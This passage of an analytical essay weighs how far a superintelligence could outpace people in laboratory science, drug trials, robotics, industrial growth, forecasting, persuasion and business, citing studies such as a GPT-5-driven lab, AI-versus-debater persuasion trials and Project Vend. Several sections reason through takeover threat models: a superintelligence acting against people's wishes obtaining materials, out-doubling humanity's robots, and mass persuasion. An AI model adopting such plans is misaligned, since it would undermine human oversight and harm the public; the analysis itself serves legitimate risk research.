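The first thrombin designs all failed because the standard sequences at their ends paired with the designed part in the middle. DNA pairing is well understood, so a more careful designer might have avoided this failure without a test. With myoglobin, the success rate fell in the second round because the researchers began to exclude strands that stuck to the test material instead of the protein. A designer would have found it harder to foresee which strands would do that.

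The researchers also replaced a general AI system with a specialised one after the first round, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the laboratory's feedback. Even so, the first round for thrombin produced nothing, so a project with only one round would have failed.

### Drugs in patients

Finding a molecule that binds to its target is only the first step in developing a drug. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite Insilico Medicine, which took 18 months to go from starting a project on pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, to having a candidate ready for preclinical testing. This normally takes at least five or six years. In 2025, about four years after choosing the candidate, the company published results from a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. AI greatly shortened the design stage, but preparing and running the trials still took years.

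Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80% to 90% of the AI-discovered drugs tested so far had passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. This was well above the industry's historical average. The success rate in phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, was about 40%, close to the historical average, though the sample was small. These results may mean that AI has become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but has not yet become much better at predicting which targets matter in a disease.

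Suppose ordinary drugs pass phase I half the time and phase II 40% of the time, so one in five passes both. Raising the phase I rate to 85% brings this to about one in three, so a company needs about three candidates per success instead of five. This saves a lot of money, but a company that could afford to test five candidates at once would save no time.

Better drugs could also shorten trials by reducing the number of patients needed. That number falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients, whom doctors can recruit more quickly. But doctors still have to follow each patient for as long as the benefits and side effects take to appear. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted had studied effects three months after a treatment, and a better drug could not have shortened that wait.

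### Laboratories that language models direct

In an autonomous laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such a laboratory to compare a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next test. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and the program had to find a mixture that absorbed light the same way as a target. The table shows how many mixtures each program tried before it succeeded.

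| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 |

The researchers hid from Claude that the task involved colours, so it had to learn from the results. It began each time with five tests: an equal mixture of all four liquids, then each liquid alone. The statistical method began with 12 random mixtures. On each of the first two targets, Claude needed 11 fewer tests than the statistical method, and its shorter opening accounted for seven of those. A different setup for the statistical method might have removed much of the gap.

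On the third target, Claude eventually concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise. It then ran simulations to look for a slight improvement, but these did not reduce the error. This is a small laboratory example of irreducible error, where more thinking does not help.

Each test in this experiment took about five minutes. The best-known project of this kind was slower and much larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 cut the cost by 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422.

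It used many tests to do this. The laboratory tried about 30,000 different mixtures by one of the paper's counts and 36,000 by another. Nobody gave the same task to human experts or to a statistical method with the same robots, so we can't tell how many tests GPT-5's reasoning saved. In the first three rounds, another language model, instructed to act as a senior scientist, scored the designs before they were tested. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so at least in this case, the model's scores were not a clear substitute for experiments.

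People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too much, they changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 Internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but so many things had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. Its designs were reliable, however, with basic errors in only two of 480 plates. One of these errors, a mistake in converting units, produced a plate of mixtures containing only two sugars.

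The chemical reactions took up little of the six months. Each usually took 20 hours, so six rounds run one after another would take five days. Presumably most of the remaining time went on preparation, changes to the procedure and getting hundreds of plates through shared machines. A superintelligence with more robots and better organisation could have removed much of that delay without predicting any results. Delays in drug trials are different because they depend on how fast biological processes happen in patients' bodies.

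When reasoning gets faster, laboratory work speeds up by a smaller factor. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalyst study in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning across 160 experiments, while an AI agent spent about one hour. With the agent, the laboratory completed only twice as many experiments in a given period.

Language models may also learn less from experiments than they appear to. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) mentions research in which experimenters shuffled the results at random before returning them. An agent that was learning from the results should have changed its choices, but the language-model agents were insensitive to the feedback. Such an agent relies on what it already knew, so extra rounds of experiments help it little. Claude's success with the disguised colour task is evidence that newer models can do better, at least on a simple problem.

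Some scientists report that AI has already saved them experiments. In an immunology case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 Pro interpreted the researchers' data within minutes and suggested controls that would separate two possible explanations. The researchers believe this made them less likely to pursue unnecessary experiments that would have taken many months. But nobody ran the project without GPT-5 Pro for comparison, and the model recommended several further experiments that the researchers would need before they could publish.

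Materials science has a similar shortage of tests. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. It worked this quickly by performing the reactions in tiny droplets. The report also discusses an article by Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who observes that programs now propose materials faster than laboratories can test them. He hopes that laboratories will share results automatically and so repeat fewer experiments.

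### Working through human hands

A superintelligence without robots would need people to carry out its instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well language models could guide beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the Internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025.

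In the trial, four of 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI having more than doubled the chance of success or having cut it by three-quarters.

Other results favoured the AI group slightly. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

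The trial tested how much mid-2025 models helped novices, and a superintelligence could do far more. It would make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, and it could hire professionals instead of undergraduates. The result is still relevant to plans in which an AI sends written instructions to strangers, as in Yudkowsky's example of proteins ordered by email. Those instructions would have to work for the people carrying them out, and some of what a skilled technician knows is hard to put into words. YouTube's popularity with the novices suggests that they wanted to see somebody do the work.

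### Robots in simulation and in reality

Robots could reduce this dependence on people, but they too have to learn physical skills. Racing is a useful comparison because machines have competed with people both in simulators and on real courses. In 2022 Sony reported that its program GT Sophy had beaten some of the world's best players of the driving simulator *Gran Turismo*. The program could practise in the same simulator it later raced in, so it didn't have to adjust for differences between the two.

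A team at the University of Zurich built Swift, a program that flies a small racing drone. Swift learned in simulation, and the team corrected the simulator with recordings of real flights. In results published in 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. This 60% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 70 Elo points, whereas Stockfish leads Carlsen by almost 700 in chess. Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi.

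Table tennis is less predictable than a fixed course, because a human opponent decides where the ball goes. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a table-tennis robot against 29 people. It won every match against beginners and 55% against intermediate players, and lost every match against advanced players. The robot had trained in a simulator, to which its developers repeatedly added the shots it faced when playing people. Simulation replaced a great many physical practice shots, but the robot still needed real opponents.

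These results fit the narrowing reading, since the machines' leads are much smaller than in chess. But like the programs that play games with hidden information, these machines were among the first to compete with people at their tasks, and later ones may be far better. The size of the lead in the drone races also seems to have depended largely on avoiding collisions, and more practice might reduce those collisions. Most physical tasks are less tidy than a race. *An AI-native experimental laboratory*, a 2025 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports that autonomous experimental systems have mostly kept to simple procedures with a single goal. The Chalmers University system described in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* (The Brighter Side of News) generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, but people still did some of the physical work. Sisson's 2026 Scientific American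 article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes another common arrangement in its title.

### Materials and factories

Even an agent with capable robots needs materials for them to work on. GPT-5 had no factories of its own, so people had to supply the materials for its project. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, and Ginkgo's staff bought those that were on sale. It also proposed several enzymes, but the staff could not find suppliers for most of them, so those went untested. Ginkgo grew the bacteria for the extract, and another company produced the DNA in bulk. A superintelligence acting against people's wishes would have to buy, steal or make all of these materials, or persuade somebody to provide them.

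But existing equipment may be enough. Qin and colleagues built their laboratory from commercially available machines and supermarket food colouring, and GPT-5 set its record on robots that Ginkgo already had. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the model found low-cost mixtures that nobody had tested in this arrangement, because there are so many possible mixtures. Sina Tech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a University of Toronto team has gone further with a "self-building laboratory", in which an AI constructs a digital copy of the laboratory and then completes a real chemistry experiment. If better use of ordinary machines can produce results that their owners missed, a superintelligence might need very little new hardware.

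The strength of this reply depends on the goal. Ginkgo's software allowed GPT-5 to choose only from ingredients and volumes that the robots could handle, so it found a much cheaper recipe for a known process, not a new process. OpenAI also acknowledges that the results concern one protein and one production system, and that experienced people had to supervise the work. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced only six in clearly visible amounts. To make a new kind of computer chip, an agent would need machines that no ordinary laboratory has. It could send its design to an existing chip factory, but the factory's owners could ask what the chip was for.

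Genewein and colleagues apply the same point to AI research. Digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for physical experiments, and there are limits to how much anyone can speed up the manufacture of better chips. They add that more capable systems might start with better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments, which would shorten the total wait.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated in 2025 how fast industry could grow if AI did all the thinking. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, doubling the stock about once a year with current technology. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. The last estimate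 is much more speculative than the others because it relies on comparisons with living organisms and on how costs have fallen in other industries.

Ten doublings multiply a stock of robots by about 1,000, which takes a decade at one doubling a year and ten weeks at one a week. The difference between the second stage and the third therefore matters more than almost anything else in such a forecast, and it depends on technology that somebody would first have to develop through experiments.

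Fast growth would not by itself put a superintelligence ahead, because people could use AI to expand their own industry. If humans started with 1,000 times as many robots as a superintelligence and both doubled their robots every year, the superintelligence would never catch up. If it doubled its robots every six months instead, it would catch up after about ten years, provided people let it keep building that long.

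## Forecasting, persuasion and business: noisy feedback from people

Nobody can rerun an election the way a chemist can repeat a reaction, and a customer who turns down an offer today may accept it tomorrow. If irreducible error limits a superintelligence anywhere, dealings with people are a likely place. Two critics of the idea of superintelligence have made predictions about this that are specific enough to test.

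### Two predictions about human limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but they think it can far outperform people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that chance plays a large part in many other tasks, which makes irreducible error high, and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit".

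They give forecasting and persuasion as examples. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Persuading someone to agree with a claim doesn't count, because agreeing requires no sacrifice. They also give little weight to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

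Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions are not yet precise. They don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration. A poorly calibrated forecaster might give a 90% probability to events that happen only 80% of the time. An AI that won only by avoiding such errors might not count as meaningfully better.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

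Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 60% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Here the irreducible error is 0.21 and the forecaster's error adds only 0.01, so a perfect forecast would improve the expected score by less than 5%.

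Luck makes such a small gap hard to detect. The worse forecaster would finish ahead about 22% of the time over 50 independent questions like this one. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 questions.

A small gap in scores can still be worth a lot of money over many bets. If a contract that pays £1 when an event happens sells for 60p, a buyer who knows the true chance is 70% expects a return of about 17% on each purchase.

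Someone who has seen unpublished polls might correctly give the same event a 95% chance, which lowers the irreducible error to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore holds only if neither better data nor better analysis would help much.

### Forecasting tournaments

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, while humans took third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data.

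Questions in the Cup included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. This scoring presumably helps a program that can check the news at any hour. The Cup is only a loose test of the prediction, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the questions ranged well beyond geopolitics.

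Metaculus also runs a closer test, in which a team of ten selected Pro Forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won. The table combines Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with Wilson's (2026) figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value.

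| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Metaculus reports that the spring round alone had 297 scored questions and 173 bots. In February 2026, it projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Pros still held the top four places on the summer leaderboard of individuals and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

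Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the bots have not beaten a team of trained humans. It is less clear that the humans are near a limit. If they are, the bots should level off at about the Pros' score; otherwise, they should pass it. A tie fits both outcomes, because bots about to overtake the Pros would first draw level with them. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening.

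### How much the benchmarks prove

The other main comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best language models in October 2025. The post mentions a recent podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, a guess that has held up much better than Silver's.

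In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and its market questions from prediction platforms. Seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, where good answers more often require judgement about one-off events.

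"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For four of the systems, the institute gives p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, so luck could easily explain the differences, but this doesn't show that there are none. In addition, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

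Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the question, disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams do better, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. It also objects that some of the market questions were too easy to answer from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The benchmark also shows forecasters the market price, which they can copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

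Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, corrected for the number of comparisons and found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August beat those prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if market prices already contain most of what anyone can know. But it would also happen if the best systems mostly copied the price, and then the scores would be little evidence of where the limit is.

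Betting results give some evidence that forecasters can beat market prices. One developer behind Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but a market with many gamblers will always have a few spectacular winners. The company FutureSearch gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 in about three months.

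Good Judgment cites a retrospective test by the Financial Times in which an AI predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market, but no better. According to its own output, the AI relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions, and that before a rate cut in September 2025 their forecast stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. One correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of better judgement, since it improves on the market's Brier score by less than 0.01 and would have received the worst possible score if the cut had not come.

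### From better forecasts to better plans

AI's progress in forecasting seems to come largely from doing more research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but human forecasters often use judgement only because proper analysis would take too long. Speed therefore matters in forecasting, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider it irrelevant to most tasks.

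In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit of what can be predicted, but nobody knows whether superforecasters are close to it.

Predicting who will win an election is less useful to a planner than knowing how a particular action would change the result, which is harder and isn't measured by these tournaments. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that a test about a year earlier had found it significantly worse on questions like "if X happens, how likely is Y?". Experts told the author that AI was probably still behind superforecasters on these.

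People also react to predictions about them. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* observes that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, whereas governments respond to one another's moves. If a superintelligence predicts that a government will leave a port undefended and sends ships there, the government may see the ships and defend the port. Such reactions limit forecasts, but they also let the superintelligence act to make its own prediction come true, which a weather forecaster can't do.

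The tournament results therefore support a modest version of the view that an open-ended world narrows a superintelligence's advantage. On questions that resolve within months, today's best systems and the best humans perform roughly equally, and the score formula shows why even a perfect system might not lead by much. There are hardly any results for questions that take years to resolve. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better on those, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

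### Persuasion in text conversations

The persuasion results give much less support to the claim that humans are near a limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

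The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the random laypeople. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
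| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis, in which the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. In two four-hour coaching sessions, they practised against that AI, learned how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have written instead. Their improvement was not statistically significant. After allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect significantly above the AI's.

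Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers then made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner had been making things up.

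So the AI argued no better than a coached debater, message for message, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But they expected human slowness to matter in few tasks, and here it accounted for the AI's whole lead. They could answer that their prediction should allow for slow writing, as it does for other minor human weaknesses. But a superintelligence in a real contest would have no reason to write at human speed, and it could also hold a million conversations at once.

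In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p.

Even this study doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that people be persuaded against their self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and a £1 donation is a smaller sacrifice than the £20 donation they had already discounted. The study counts against their broad claim that human persuaders are near the limit, but it doesn't test their narrower prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, calls the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion falsified or soon to be falsified, which is premature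 for persuasion against self-interest.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An agent that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, which would give rivals more chances to reach them too.

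More speed alone would probably not make a superintelligence much more persuasive. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 was associated with about four more points of persuasion. If persuasion keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, another tripling would add about four more, but each message would be some 900 words long, and many people would stop reading. The study provides much less evidence about new methods of persuasion. The researchers told the AI to use strategies that earlier research had found effective, so they measured how well it carried out a known approach. A superintelligence might discover approaches that no debater or researcher has thought of, as the widening reading predicts for a subject as poorly understood as human psychology.

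### An AI shopkeeper

In the best-known test of AI in business, people did most of the persuading. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the test, describes how the model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind.

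None of these mistakes had much to do with noisy feedback. The $100 offer was clear feedback, and an ordinary shopkeeper would have taken it. The experiment exposed weaknesses of that model but provides very little evidence about how a superintelligence would do.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers. Another AI acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. But the agents remained easy to manipulate. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a version of the shopkeeper to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

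A much better shopkeeper would eventually fix all the obvious mistakes and then have to learn from its sales. Suppose a shop has 100 visitors a week, 20% of whom buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new layout would raise this to 25%. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting such a difference needs about 2,200 visitors, which would take 22 weeks. An online shop with 100,000 visitors a day could finish the same test in about half an hour.

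A superintelligence in the small shop would need just as many visitors if it relied on the same test. It might skip the test because it had already learned from other shops what customers like, or it might start with the online business. Noisy feedback from customers therefore protects small competitors less than it seems, since whoever has the most customers can average out the noise fastest. At first, the business with the most customers would usually be an existing company rather than a newly built machine.

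### More code and few more releases

When AI speeds up one part of a business and people still do the rest, final output can grow much less than the part that was sped up. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Lin Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

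Before code is released, somebody has to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and make them work with everything else. If people still do those jobs at their old speed, much of the gain from faster coding is lost. Suppose each release needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, one after the other, and coding originally took about 36% of the time. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%.

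The true share could be quite different, because 180% is the highest figure, not the average. Some of the extra activity may also have gone into larger releases, or into small changes that nobody would have bothered to make before.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to last, because organisations change slowly and much of what their staff know is not written down. Their example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors did little to raise factory productivity. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

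A superintelligence could avoid part of this delay by doing the other work as well. It could review its own code in seconds, and a company it ran from the start would have no old habits to change. It would still have to wait for customers, who have limited time for new software. If releases rise by 30% and total downloads stay the same, the average release gets 23% fewer downloads. A superintelligence with better programs than everyone else's could then take most of its users from competitors, so its relative advantage could be large even if the industry hardly grew.
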